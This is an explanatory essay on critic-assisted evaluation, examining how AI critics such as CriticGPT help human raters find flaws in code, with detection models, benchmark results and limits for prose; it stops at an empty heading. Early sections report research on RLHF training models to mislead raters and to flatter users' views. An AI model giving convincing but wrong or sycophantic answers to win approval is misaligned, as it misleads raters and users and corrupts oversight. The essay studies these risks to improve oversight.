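# Why code suits critic-assisted evaluation, and what changes when the answer is prose

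## How a critic helps a rater judge an answer

In critic-assisted evaluation, a person reads a question and an AI model's answer, along with a second model's comments on the answer's flaws, and then gives a verdict. A company pays this person, called the rater, for judgments it can use to train or evaluate its models. Research papers also call raters contractors, labelers or annotators. The second model is the critic, and its full output on one answer is a critique, which usually contains several separate claims. The rater can reject any of these claims and remains responsible for the verdict.

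The clearest published gains from critic assistance are in reviewing computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe CriticGPT, a critic that OpenAI trained to review ChatGPT's Python code. They report that raters preferred reviews by people who had its help to reviews by people working alone about 60% of the time. How much of that gain depended on the answers being code matters to anyone who wants a critic for essays, medical explanations or policy memos. A programmer can often run a program to check whether a claimed bug is real, the bug usually sits on particular lines, and most programmers who look at it will agree that it is a bug. These properties matter at different steps in how a critique changes a rater's verdict, so this section describes those steps first.

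### Why developers use human judgments

Developers use human judgment when they cannot write down what a good answer is. Nobody has a formula for the right reply to a person who is panicking about tomorrow's presentation, but most people can say which of two replies is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on that ability. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow a user's questions. Second, they collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, which predicts how well people will like an answer. Third, they adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

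RLHF is now only one part of this later stage of training. Another part, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the rater with an automatic check, such as a set of tests that a program must pass. Developers still need raters for code because many everyday requests to a coding assistant come with no tests, and users want more than code that passes tests. Developers also need people to evaluate finished models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing among the tasks of its crowd workers.

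### What happens when a rater misses a flaw

Suppose a rater compares two answers, one that reads smoothly but contains a subtle error and another that is clumsy but correct. The rater misses the error and prefers the smooth answer. The reward model learns only from that preference, which doesn't show whether the answer was right or just looked right. If raters make this mistake often enough, training pushes the language model toward smooth answers with subtle errors. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) gave this risk as the reason for building critics, since people cannot be relied on to catch every bug in a large program or every false statement in a long piece of writing.

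Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three easily confused quantities: the true quality of an answer, which careful experts with unlimited time would establish; the score a hurried rater gives; and the reward model's estimate of that score. Training directly raises only the estimate, and true quality rises with it only as far as the two agree.

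Raters' errors do the most harm when they lean in one direction. *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* reports that people and reward models sometimes prefer a convincingly written answer that flatters the user's view to a truthful one. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026) show formally that the effect of RLHF depends on the covariance, in the model before RLHF, between endorsing the user's belief and earning a high learned reward. If answers that endorse the belief tend to score higher, training produces more of them.

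It is much less clear how large the damage is in ordinary training. Wen and colleagues reported that RLHF raised human approval by 6 to 14 percentage points in three experiments while correctness barely changed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code, and their paper *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* describes serious faults in it. In the reading-comprehension task, the training program cut the stories so short that 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer, and the reward model was not given the story at all. When they repaired one of the three experiments and also moved to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the part with human raters, and they accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. A reward model without access to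 the story can judge an argument only by how plausible it sounds, and a rater who cannot check an answer is in much the same position.

### From critique to verdict

Answers get harder to judge as models improve. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), ChatGPT's mistakes become more subtle as it becomes more accurate. A critic does part of the search for those mistakes, but its critique affects the evaluation only if the rater acts on it.

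One of CriticGPT's published examples shows how a critique can lead a rater to lower a score. A user wanted a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's function checked whether the file's full path started with "/safedir". CriticGPT quoted that line and warned that an attacker could bypass the check with a similarly named directory. The rater then has to find the flagged line, which the quotation makes easy, and test the claim. A path such as "/safedir-old/passwords.txt" confirms it, because the path starts with "/safedir" and passes the check even though the file is outside the directory. Next, the rater decides whether the flaw matters. It clearly does here, because the user's one condition was that the function not open files outside "/safedir". Finally, the rater lowers the score. If any of these steps fails, the score stays the same.

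The same critique also listed as a flaw that the function opens files only for reading. This was true, but the user had not asked to write to them. A true claim too minor to affect the judgment is a nitpick, and it wastes the rater's time. A false claim, called a "hallucinated bug" in the papers on code, reports a flaw that is not there. It can do more harm than a nitpick, because a rater who believes it marks down a good answer. Raters do not accept every comment, however. People who were given a draft review from the critic by McAleese and colleagues commonly kept some comments unchanged and deleted others.

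Recall and precision measure the critic itself. Recall is the share of an answer's real flaws that the critic names, and precision is the share of its claims that are true. If a critic makes six claims about an answer with four real flaws, and three claims each correctly name a different flaw while the other three are false, recall is 75% and precision is 50%. Nitpicks need a separate count, since a critique made up entirely of nitpicks would have perfect precision. A critic that does better on recall tends to do worse on precision. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but longer critiques were also more likely to include false claims and nitpicks.

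Where to settle between the two depends on what a check costs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe OpenAI's later code reviewer and give a formula for the value of showing a claim to a person:

P(correct) × value of the problem avoided − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that catching a real flaw is worth 10 units, checking a claim subtracts 2, and a false alarm subtracts another 5. A claim is then worth showing if it has more than about a 47% chance of being correct. If checking subtracts 4, the threshold rises to 60%. The harder claims are to check, the more precise a critic has to be before it is worth reading. Trębacz and colleagues gave up some recall to get that precision, arguing that engineers will bypass a noisy reviewer. They accept more false alarms in automatic checks during training,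 which don't take up engineers' attention.

### A small model of assisted detection

A little arithmetic shows why a good critic is not enough. The model below is an illustration, and it assumes that its probabilities are independent of one another. Take one real flaw in one answer. Let *p* be the chance that the rater finds it unaided, *c* the chance that the critic names it, and *a* the chance that the rater accepts a true claim. The flaw escapes only if the rater misses it and the critique also fails to get it across, so:

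Assisted detection = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − c·a)

False claims need a second line. Let *f* be the number of false claims the critic makes about an answer and *b* the chance that the rater accepts one:

False claims accepted per answer = f·b

The table runs the same critic twice, once where claims are easy to check and once where they are hard.

| | Easy checking | Hard checking |
|---|---|---|
| Rater finds the flaw unaided (p) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
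| Critic names the flaw (c) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Rater accepts a true claim (a) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| False claims per answer (f) | 1 | 1 |
| Rater accepts a false claim (b) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| **Assisted detection** | **0.74** | **0.59** |
| **False claims accepted per answer** | **0.1** | **0.4** |

With the same critic, hard checking cuts detection from 0.74 to 0.59 and lets through four times as many false claims. Even a critic that named every flaw (c = 1) would raise detection only to 0.72 with hard checking, still below the 0.74 that the ordinary critic achieves with easy checking.

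The difference between *a* and *b* matters more than either value alone. A rater who believes everything the critic says has *a* = *b* = 1, and one who ignores the critic has *a* = *b* = 0. Trusting the critic more raises both values. To accept more true claims without accepting more false ones, the rater needs a way to tell them apart.

The closest measurement of this outside code comes from Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). Raters judged whether single sentences from an AI's answers were accurate, and different groups got different kinds of help from an AI fact-checker. The results below cover 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence. Where its verdict was right, search results and quoted evidence alone raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. Where it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without,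 a difference that was not significant. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts brought accuracy to 86% where the verdict was right, but raters then did significantly worse than unaided raters where it was wrong. In the model's terms, evidence raised *a* and left *b* about the same, while reasoning and verdicts raised both. The match is loose because these raters judged sentences, not a critic's claims about flaws.

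In a later round, after raters had practised, evidence no longer gave a significant gain, and a version with verdicts and confidence scores made accuracy worse. The model can explain the smaller gain, because the gain from a critic is (1 − p)·c·a, which shrinks as raters get better at finding flaws themselves. It does not explain why help would lower accuracy.

The model's weakest assumption is that the rater and the critic miss flaws independently. A flaw subtle enough to get past the rater may well get past the critic too, which would make the true gain smaller than the formula gives. The critic may also change *p*. Trębacz and colleagues worry that teams will treat a clean review as a guarantee, and a rater who stops searching altogether has p = 0. Detection then falls to c·a, which is 0.63 with easy checking and 0.42 with hard. Both are still above the unaided 0.3, but every flaw the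 critic misses goes through.

### Where the properties of code enter

Being able to run a program affects both *a* and *b*. If a rater runs the program on the input that the critic says will break it, a failure is good reason to accept the critic's claim, and correct behavior is good reason to reject it. Prose often has no equivalent test, so the rater relies on how convincing the critique sounds.

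Pinning a flaw to a line affects *c* and the time each check takes. CriticGPT attaches each comment to a quoted piece of the answer, which suits flaws that occur in a specific place. If a flaw is spread over the whole answer, the critic has no obvious passage to quote, and the rater may have to reread everything to check it. A rater with ten claims to check in a few minutes will check some of them badly or not at all, which brings *a* and *b* closer together.

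Agreement among experts plays a different role because the model assumes it. The quantity *p* assumes there is a flaw to find, and every other quantity depends on claims being either true or false. If two competent people can study a claim for unlimited time and still disagree about whether it describes a flaw, accepting it is correct by one person's standard and an error by the other's. Recall and precision then depend on who is asked. Readers often can't tell from published work how serious this problem is. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026) cites a review that found that most major RLHF papers report no statistics on agreement between raters in their methods sections.

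### Why OpenAI chose code

In an appendix headed "Why code", McAleese and colleagues give three reasons for working on code. First, OpenAI's main plan for alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, was to build an AI research assistant to do large amounts of alignment research, much of which would be programming. Second, less buggy code would have immediate practical value, because writing code was already a major use of language models and insecure code can compromise systems in daily use. Third, code allows "crisp" evaluation, which is less subjective than evaluating open-ended dialogue.

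Only the last of these reasons is relevant to whether a critic will work elsewhere. The first two are reasons to care about code, and they would hold even if critics did nothing for raters. The paper's stated goal was a method for long-form, open-ended tasks with no automatic measure of success, so code was a convenient place to start on a wider problem. According to the paper, crispness makes it only "(somewhat) easier" to evaluate whether the problems a critic finds are real and important. Running the program can often show that a problem is real, but the rater still has to judge whether it is important, in code as in prose.

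## What the experiments with critics on code found

The 60% figure for CriticGPT shows which critiques raters preferred, not whether critiques helped them score ChatGPT's answers more accurately. A separate experiment in the same paper tested whether critiques helped people judge a program correctly and found no significant benefit. Companies have since used critics on real code, which has produced a different kind of evidence.

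### How the CriticGPT study worked

McAleese and colleagues took nearly all their material from OpenAI's RLHF data. They kept ChatGPT answers that were at least half Python by line count, extracted the largest block of code from each and discarded the rest. In these tests, CriticGPT therefore never had to judge ChatGPT's explanations of its code, the part of the answer most like an essay or a memo.

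The people who wrote critiques came from the pool of raters who trained ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline a task, though they declined only 4% of tasks. When they worked with CriticGPT, they opened a form that already contained its critique.

The tests used two sets of bugs. Raters had found the first set during ordinary work, when they gave an answer a low score and described a clear problem with it. Raters created the second set by adding subtle bugs to ChatGPT's code, then describing each bug as though they had caught it in a review. The researchers also gave these raters a critic and asked them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs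 noticeably harder for both critics and the research team to find.

Planting a bug in the code gives raters a known flaw to look for, so they can at least check whether a critic's critique mentions it. Without a known flaw, a rater may not notice that the critique missed something important, and may struggle to check an obscure complaint.

Raters then compared four critiques of the same program at a time. They could see a description of the known bug, but not whether a person or a model had written each critique. They scored each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it named that bug, whether it missed any severe problems, and whether it contained nitpicks or false claims, and they also gave it an overall rating. Raters agreed most on whether a critique named the known bug. In the evaluation, nobody rated their own critiques.

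OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, by RLHF on comparisons of this kind, with a reward model that predicted how raters would rank critiques. Most of the training code contained planted bugs. Versions trained only on unmodified code did much worse in automated tests. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because raters agreed too little about critiques of that code to give a good training signal. A critic for prose may therefore need planted flaws for training as well as testing.

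### What help from CriticGPT changed

The table gives the results on bugs that people had already found.

| Critiques compared | Win rate of the first | 69% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against unassisted people | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| People with CriticGPT against unassisted people | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

A tie counts as half a win, so the win rate would be 50% if the help made no difference. The 69% intervals are about half as wide as the usual 95% ones. A 95% interval for the assisted critiques would run from roughly 56% to 65%, so the benefit is moderate but very unlikely to be due to chance.

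Critiques by people using CriticGPT did no better against those of unassisted people than CriticGPT's own critiques did. The teams' critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and contained fewer false claims and nitpicks, though still more than those of people working alone. The participants typically spent 50 minutes on a critique and could run the code. People with less time and nothing to run might remove fewer false claims, so the improvement from adding a person is the part of this result least likely to hold outside code.

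On planted bugs, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. Even ChatGPT, which had no special training as a critic, caught many more of these bugs than people did. McAleese and colleagues think some people could outperform the models. They attribute the human reviewers' worse results mainly to shorter reviews, then to gaps in knowledge (of particular Python libraries, for example), and then to the difficulty of the bugs. These causes aren't unique to code. A rater checking a medical explanation may also write too little and know too little, which is some reason to expect a critic to help there.

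However, the 80% figure is a poor guide to ordinary errors. CriticGPT was trained mostly on planted bugs, and RLHF trained it to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among them. The bugs that people had found are more natural but also easier to catch, because a person had already spotted each one. They don't include the natural errors that raters miss, which a critic is meant to catch.

### Catching more and claiming more

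RLHF made CriticGPT cautious, so its critiques could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's on the bugs people had found, but a larger share of its claims were true. To adjust this balance without retraining the model, the researchers added a search over many possible critiques, called Force Sampling Beam Search.

The search forces the critic to start a comment whether or not it would otherwise have done so. Since each of CriticGPT's comments follows a quotation, the search program adds the mark that opens one, and the critic continues from there by selecting a passage and commenting on it. The program generates four continuations, and the reward model picks out the best two. It then opens another quotation at the end of each of those two and generates four continuations of each. After four rounds there are 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques, and the program takes the one with the highest value of:

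reward-model score + length bonus × number of highlighted passages

In a hypothetical example, a reward model gives 3.0 to a critique that highlights two passages and 2.4 to one that highlights five. With a bonus of 0.1 per highlighted passage, the shorter critique wins, 3.2 to 2.9. If the bonus is 0.3, the longer one wins, 3.9 to 3.6. The reward model still limits length, because a critique padded with weak comments gets a low score and needs a large bonus to win.

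McAleese and colleagues tried four bonuses, which produced critiques averaging two, three, four and five highlighted passages, and used the one that averaged four for their main results. Higher bonuses made critiques more comprehensive but also led to more false claims and nitpicks. The same search made ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive too, but they weren't very precise at any setting, so search could not replace training. For a given rate of false claims and nitpicks, teams of people and CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than CriticGPT alone could at any setting.

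Nobody knows which setting is best for collecting training data. Finding out would require a separate round of RLHF data collection at each setting, which McAleese and colleagues considered too expensive.

### The contest programs

The negative result is in an appendix, but it deserves as much attention as the positive one because it comes from the only part of the paper where people's verdicts are checked against a known right answer.

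The researchers used hard, contest-style programming problems, where a test suite decides whether a solution is correct. ChatGPT seldom solved them, so the researchers generated many solutions until they had pairs in which one program passed the tests and the other failed. Raters then had 20 minutes to pick the correct program from a pair without running either one. Critiques of the two programs had only a small, statistically non-significant effect on the raters' accuracy.

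McAleese and colleagues suspect that the cause was an imbalance in computing effort. They drew many samples to find the solutions but gave the critic only one attempt at each program, and the critic could not spot the resulting bugs. The critic was also an early version that did not use the search. In the model of assisted detection, *c*, the chance that the critic names the flaw, was low.

The rule against running code may have made matters worse. Raters in the main study could test a claim by running the program, while these raters had to judge it by reading. They also saw critiques of both programs. A report of a serious bug in the passing program was almost certainly false, but a rater who could not tell might let it cancel out a true report about the failing program. The experiment cannot show how much this mattered, because the critic, the time limit and the difficulty of the problems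 also differed from the main study. A direct test would let half the raters run the programs and keep everything else the same.

Raters of prose usually work under similar conditions, with limited time and nothing they can run. The contest result is therefore a reason for caution about using critics on prose, but it is weak evidence that critics fail whenever raters cannot run something. The critic itself missed the bugs, and a stronger critic might find them. McAleese and colleagues expected the same test to become informative once critics were capable enough.

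### What the study left untested

CriticGPT reviewed short pieces of code. The answers in its training data averaged fewer than 400 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and the critic had no other files to consult. The researchers did not study bugs spread over many lines. CriticGPT made fewer false claims than ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues describe the absolute rate as "quite high". OpenAI's summary of the work acknowledged that raters sometimes label an answer wrongly after seeing a false claim from the critic.

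A more serious gap is that OpenAI did not compare a model trained on assisted ratings with one trained on unassisted ratings, even though the purpose of the work is to train better models. McAleese and colleagues assume that catching more bugs will improve the model, but they acknowledge that a critic may remove some human biases and introduce others. If the new biases appear consistently in the ratings, they could make RLHF less effective.

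### Critics in real code review since 2025

Companies now use critics mainly to review pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. As of October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer handled more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. The person reading the comments is often the author of the change and wants it merged, unlike a rater in critic-assisted evaluation, who only has to judge the answer and has no stake in it.

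Trębacz, who also worked on CriticGPT, and colleagues write that the earlier research dealt with simpler tasks and was not suitable for practical deployment. Their reviewer can read a whole repository (all of a project's files) and run code. When they gave GPT-5 these two abilities, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The rate was 46% on changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 53% on changes written by people. More than 80% of reactions to its comments were positive, though people who react may not be typical.

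In an independent study, *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers in 341 open-source Python projects. Developers marked the discussion as resolved for 72.9% of Copilot's comments, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. These rates are not comparable with OpenAI's 52.7%, because a developer can mark a discussion as resolved without changing any code. They are also weak evidence of which tool is best at finding bugs, because functional defects accounted for 88.6% of Codex's resolved comments but only 18.1% of Copilot's, many of which concerned documentation or other ways to write the code. Rates also vary widely between studies, and Cynthia and colleagues cite earlier work in which 60–70% of comments stayed unresolved.

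The share of comments that are wrong is harder to establish. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of comments that developers had left unresolved. In 67 of them, or 14%, developers rejected the comment as incorrect. In another 112 they replied that the code was deliberate, and in 114 they had accepted the comment without marking it as resolved. The 14% is not an error rate for all comments, because only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments had received any reply, and there is no record of the mistake when everyone ignores a wrong comment. The 112 replies about deliberate code show a separate problem, since a comment can describe the code accurately and still misjudge what its author wanted. A critic reading a policy memo could easily misjudge the writer's purpose in the same way.

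Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* gives a much lower error figure for a system that checks suspected bugs before reporting them. The company's engineers marked fewer than 1% of the system's findings as incorrect. This is a vendor's figure for its own product, and it again counts only the mistakes that someone noticed and reported. A better estimate requires checking a sample of comments, including those that developers didn't respond to. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) describes such a check. Experienced engineers graded comments on recent changes to open-source projects for correctness and importance. Comments from a model trained specifically for code review were less likely to be incorrect or unimportant.

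Of the deployed systems, Meta's reviewer has the subject matter closest to prose. *A Note on Code Quality Score* (Wong, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) describes a critic that looks for problems such as poor readability and duplicated logic, which take more judgment to assess than whether a program crashes. A second model scores each claim from 0 to 10, and the system drops weak claims before engineers see them. Meta has rolled it out to more than 5,000 engineers, and users' weekly helpfulness rate is about 60%. This suggests that critics can be somewhat useful on less clear-cut matters, although a comment that an engineer finds helpful may still be wrong.

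### What the benchmarks measure

Unlike figures on how developers respond to comments, benchmarks can show what a critic missed, because they start from problems that somebody has already identified.

*CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) uses bugs that developers reported and fixed in open-source Python projects, and traces each back to the pull request that introduced it. A critic reviews that pull request without knowing about the bug. Another model then judges whether any comment identifies the bug, and whether the remaining comments are useful. The critics in the table below either reviewed the code once or went back over it with instructions to look for bugs they had missed.

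| Model and method | Known bugs found | Useful comments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one review | 27.0% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.2, repeated search | 32.8% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5-mini, one review | 18.4% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5-mini, repeated search | 27.6% | 47.7% |

These models show the same tradeoff between catching more errors and being precise that McAleese and colleagues found in CriticGPT, and the weaker model lost more precision as it caught more errors. The share of useful comments is only a rough measure of precision, because true comments that are too minor to matter don't count as useful.

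A later version of the benchmark produced a different result. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested four models with three judges and found that repeated review raised both measures for every model. The instructions may explain the difference, because the March version pressed the critic to find missed bugs, while the November version had it criticize and revise its own review. The judging had also changed. A critic can therefore catch more bugs without becoming less precise. Trębacz and colleagues likewise found that GPT-5.1-Codex, with access to the repository, had higher recall and precision than GPT-5.

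The best systems in the November test found about a third of the known bugs. Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%, even though the judges considered 78.0% of its comments useful. A team that checked only whether the comments were useful would have rated it highly without learning how many bugs it missed. The same could easily happen with a critic of essays.

The exact percentages are uncertain. The three judges agreed on which systems did better but gave different absolute scores. Pereira and colleagues compared one judge with three expert developers on 60 comments. It matched the experts' majority view on 71.7% of them, and the experts often disagreed among themselves. Newer models have also overtaken GPT-5.2, so a third of known bugs may not be the most a model can find.

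*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) scores critics with tests instead of a model judge. Its benchmark, c-CRAB, turns human review comments into tests that fail on the original code and pass once someone has fixed the problem. A critic reviews the code, a coding agent revises it to follow the critique, and the critic gets credit if the test now passes. In one case, a human reviewer had noticed that a function for checking keyboard layouts would crash on a malformed input. Codex described the same problem in different words, and the revised code passed. A critic can also diagnose a problem correctly but get no credit because it suggests the wrong remedy. In another case, the reviewer wanted a database field that could hold text of any length. Claude Code correctly warned that the field's limit was too short but suggested a higher limit, and the revised code failed.

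Four review tools each passed between 20.1% and 32.1% of these tests, and 41.5% of the tests were passed by at least one tool. Human reviewers score 100% because the tests come from their comments. A low score shows that a critic raised different issues from the human reviewers, and those issues may still be worth raising. When Zhang and colleagues checked 92 of the tools' comments by hand, they judged 84% useful.

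Zhang and colleagues narrowed 1,313 human comments to 234. They removed praise and casual conversation, but also concerns they could not reliably test and problems the coding agent could not fix. Only 17.9% of the final tests run the code and check what it does. The others inspect the source code for the expected change.

*Code Review is a Conversation* (Tufano, 2026) argues that benchmarks like these leave out much of what reviewers do, such as asking whether a behavior is intended, comparing designs or agreeing that a concern can wait. Tufano also cites evidence that help from a language model can make reviewers slower and worse at spotting problems. Neither CR-Bench nor c-CRAB could detect this harm, because both score the critic's comments without measuring how they change a reader's judgment.

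## Can a critic's claim be settled by running the code?

A rater can settle a critic's claim with one run of the program, without having to trust the critic, if the claim names an input, the result the program should give and the result it gives instead. An input like this is a witness, a short piece of evidence that settles a claim for anyone who checks it. A comment such as "this function mishandles some paths" has no witness, so a rater could try ten paths, find nothing wrong and still not know whether the critic was mistaken.

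### Running the file-path example

One run can confirm the bug in ChatGPT's file-path function, which accepts any path that starts with "/safedir". A rater creates a directory called "/safedir-old", puts a file called "secret.txt" in it and calls the function on "/safedir-old/secret.txt". The function returns the open file when it should raise an access error.

A hurried rater could misread even this test. If the file doesn't exist, the function prints "File not found.", which looks like a refusal even though the path has passed the security check.

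CriticGPT wrote that users could exploit the check "with symlinks or by naming directories similarly", but it did not supply the path, so the rater has to turn the warning into an input. Most programmers could do that in a minute here, but harder bugs take more work. A critic that gives the exact input saves the rater all of that work.

The rater can also test the repair that CriticGPT suggested, which uses Python's commonpath function to find the deepest directory that two paths share. "/safedir-old/secret.txt" and "/safedir" share only the root directory, "/", so a function that requires the shared directory to be "/safedir" rejects the file. But the function can still open a file outside "/safedir" through a symbolic link, which is a directory entry that points to another file. It checks the link's own path, which is inside "/safedir", and then opens the file that the link points to. To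 prevent this, the function has to replace links with their real destinations, for example with Python's realpath function, before it compares the paths.

The table shows what happens with four paths, where "/safedir/link" is a symbolic link to "/other/secret.txt" and all the files exist.

| Path | Correct result | Original code | Common paths | Common paths, links resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
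| /safedir/report.txt | Open | Opens | Opens | Opens |
| /safedir-old/secret.txt | Refuse | **Opens** | Refuses | Refuses |
| /safedir/link | Refuse | **Opens** | **Opens** | Refuses |
| /safedir/../other/secret.txt | Refuse | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

CriticGPT was right about both attacks, but its suggested repair, comparing common paths, stops only one of them. A rater who confirmed the bug but accepted the repair without testing it would have approved a program that was still insecure.

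The last row shows how running the code can expose a false claim. In a path, ".." means "go up one directory", and a critic might plausibly claim that an attacker could use it to reach a file outside "/safedir". The original code works out the full path before checking it, so it blocks access to the file, and the rater can reject the claim after one run.

### The critic's other comments

CriticGPT's critique included two more comments on this function and ended with a statement that all the issues must be fixed. McAleese and colleagues note that CriticGPT caught a real vulnerability but overstated the severity of the other issues. The table lists the critique's claims separately.

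| Claim | What the rater can establish | Type of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Similarly named directories get past the check | The function opens the outside file | Executable, true |
| Symbolic links get past the check | The function opens the outside file | Executable, true |
| Comparing common paths is safer | It stops similar names but not links | Executable, partly true |
| Read-only access ignores other uses | Writing to the returned file fails | Judgment |
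| Printed errors may reveal sensitive details | The error text appears on the screen | Judgment |
| The code opens files without a specific mode | The line sets the mode to "read" | False |
| Catching every error can cause "undefined behavior" | The function prints a message and returns nothing | Overstatement |
| All these issues must be addressed | Only the security check breaks the user's condition | Overstatement |

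For the two matters of judgment, running the code establishes a fact but not how much it matters. For example, whether a printed error reveals anything sensitive depends on who can see the screen.

The complaint about catching every error is a reasonable objection to the design. If a caller passes "/safedir" itself, the function tries to open a directory as a file, prints the resulting error and returns None, Python's empty value. The calling program may then crash later, in a place that gives little clue to the cause. But the behavior isn't undefined, because the function does the same thing every time.

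Running the code can settle only three of the eight claims, but those three include the two that matter most. This is one published example, so it doesn't show what share of critics' claims about code running the code can settle in general.

In the paper's other samples, which are about encrypting and decrypting a string, CriticGPT makes very different types of claim. In one, it warned that the decryption function returned raw bytes instead of text. A rater can encrypt "hello", decrypt it and see that Python doesn't treat the result as equal to the original. In another, CriticGPT objected that the code discarded a tag that would reveal tampering. A rater can alter an encrypted message and watch the function decrypt it without an error, but the user had not mentioned tampering, so the run alone doesn't show that the answer is wrong. CriticGPT also objected to the name the code used to import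 a library. A rater can check the documentation for the name the library's developers recommend, but running the program would not help.

### What a failing run proves

A failing run proves that a program has a bug, provided the expected result is right, but passing runs prove only that the program works on the inputs the rater tried. If a program should allow access only to files in "/safedir", a single accepted path to a file elsewhere proves the bug. Even if the program refuses every such path the rater tries, an untested one might still expose a file.

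Suppose a bug appears on one input in 1,000 and the rater picks inputs at random:

P(all *n* runs pass) = 0.999ⁿ

If a program fails on one in 1,000 random inputs, a rater who tries 100 of them will see no failure about 90% of the time. The rater needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Good testers choose inputs on which programs often fail, such as empty files, very large numbers and strange names. A critic helps most when it picks an input that triggers the failure, because the rater then needs only one run.

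If a critic names an input and the program handles it correctly, the rater can reject the claim. If the critic reports an unspecified problem and a few runs pass, the claim may still be true, and rejecting it may mean dismissing a real bug. A program may also have a bug when the critique reports no problems, even if the critic ran it many times.

A computer-checked proof can cover every possible input, but it shows only that the program meets a written specification. Somebody still has to decide what the specification should require.

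### Who supplies the expected result

Software researchers call this difficulty the test-oracle problem. A test oracle is any procedure for telling a program's correct behavior from incorrect behavior. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) traces the term to William Howden's work in 1978 and describes several sources of expected results.

The clearest source of an expected result is a formal specification, which states exactly what the program must do. Of the 694 publications that Barr and colleagues collected, 317 dealt with test oracles based on specifications, though they observe that practitioners seldom write specifications. Testers can also derive an expected result from an earlier version of the program or from a known relationship between results. For example, a rater testing encryption code doesn't need to know what the encrypted message should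 look like, only that decrypting it should give back the original.

A rater can recognize some failures with almost no specification. A crash is nearly always wrong, and Barr and colleagues call the rule that identifies it an implicit oracle. The encryption code with the discarded tag crashes when given an ordinary Python string, because the library accepts only bytes. The user had asked for a function that encrypts a string, so this is a serious bug. CriticGPT's published comments don't mention it, but a rater who ran the function once would find it.

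When none of these sources is enough, a person has to decide what the program should do. This is hard for raters, who usually have only the user's request and can't ask what the user meant. They can make reasonable inferences, but these can be wrong. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* treats oracles as heuristics, which help people decide but sometimes mislead them.

Barr and colleagues define two ways for an oracle to be reliable. Let *D(a)* mean that the oracle accepts behavior *a*, and *G(a)* that the behavior is truly correct:

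Sound: *D(a)* ⇒ *G(a)*

Complete: *G(a)* ⇒ *D(a)*

A sound oracle accepts only correct behavior, and a complete one accepts all correct behavior. Tests that check too little are unsound because wrong programs can pass, while tests that require details the user never asked for are incomplete because they reject programs that work. Barr and colleagues say that an oracle can't, in general, be both sound and complete.

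### When a run leaves the question open

Vague requirements are the most common reason a run doesn't settle a claim. Suppose a critic complains that the file-path function rejects "report.txt" even though "/safedir" contains a file with that name. The function looks for the file in the program's working directory, so the rater will usually see it reject the name. But the user may have wanted short names to refer to files in "/safedir", or may have intended to supply full paths. Running the function can't show which the user wanted, and the request doesn't specify it.

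With timing faults, the expected result is clear but the failure is hard to reproduce. Even the repaired function checks a path first and opens the file afterward. An attacker who replaces the file with a symbolic link between those steps can still make the function open a file outside "/safedir". The gap may last only a tiny fraction of a second, so a rater could run the function thousands of times without seeing the failure. A critic can make the claim checkable by telling the rater to insert a pause between the two steps and swap the file during it. Without such instructions, the rater has to follow the critic's reasoning, much as with a claim about prose.

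Results can also depend on the computer running the code. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes how the research group runs a benchmark of 500 programming problems. The group leaves out 16 problems that don't run reliably on its systems, typically because a test needs internet access or a project needs incompatible versions of other software. A failure on a rater's machine may have a similar cause.

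Maintainability is even harder to test, because it concerns how easily people can understand and change the code later. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed SWE-bench's tests, some for poor code quality and others for functional errors the tests missed.

### When the tests are wrong

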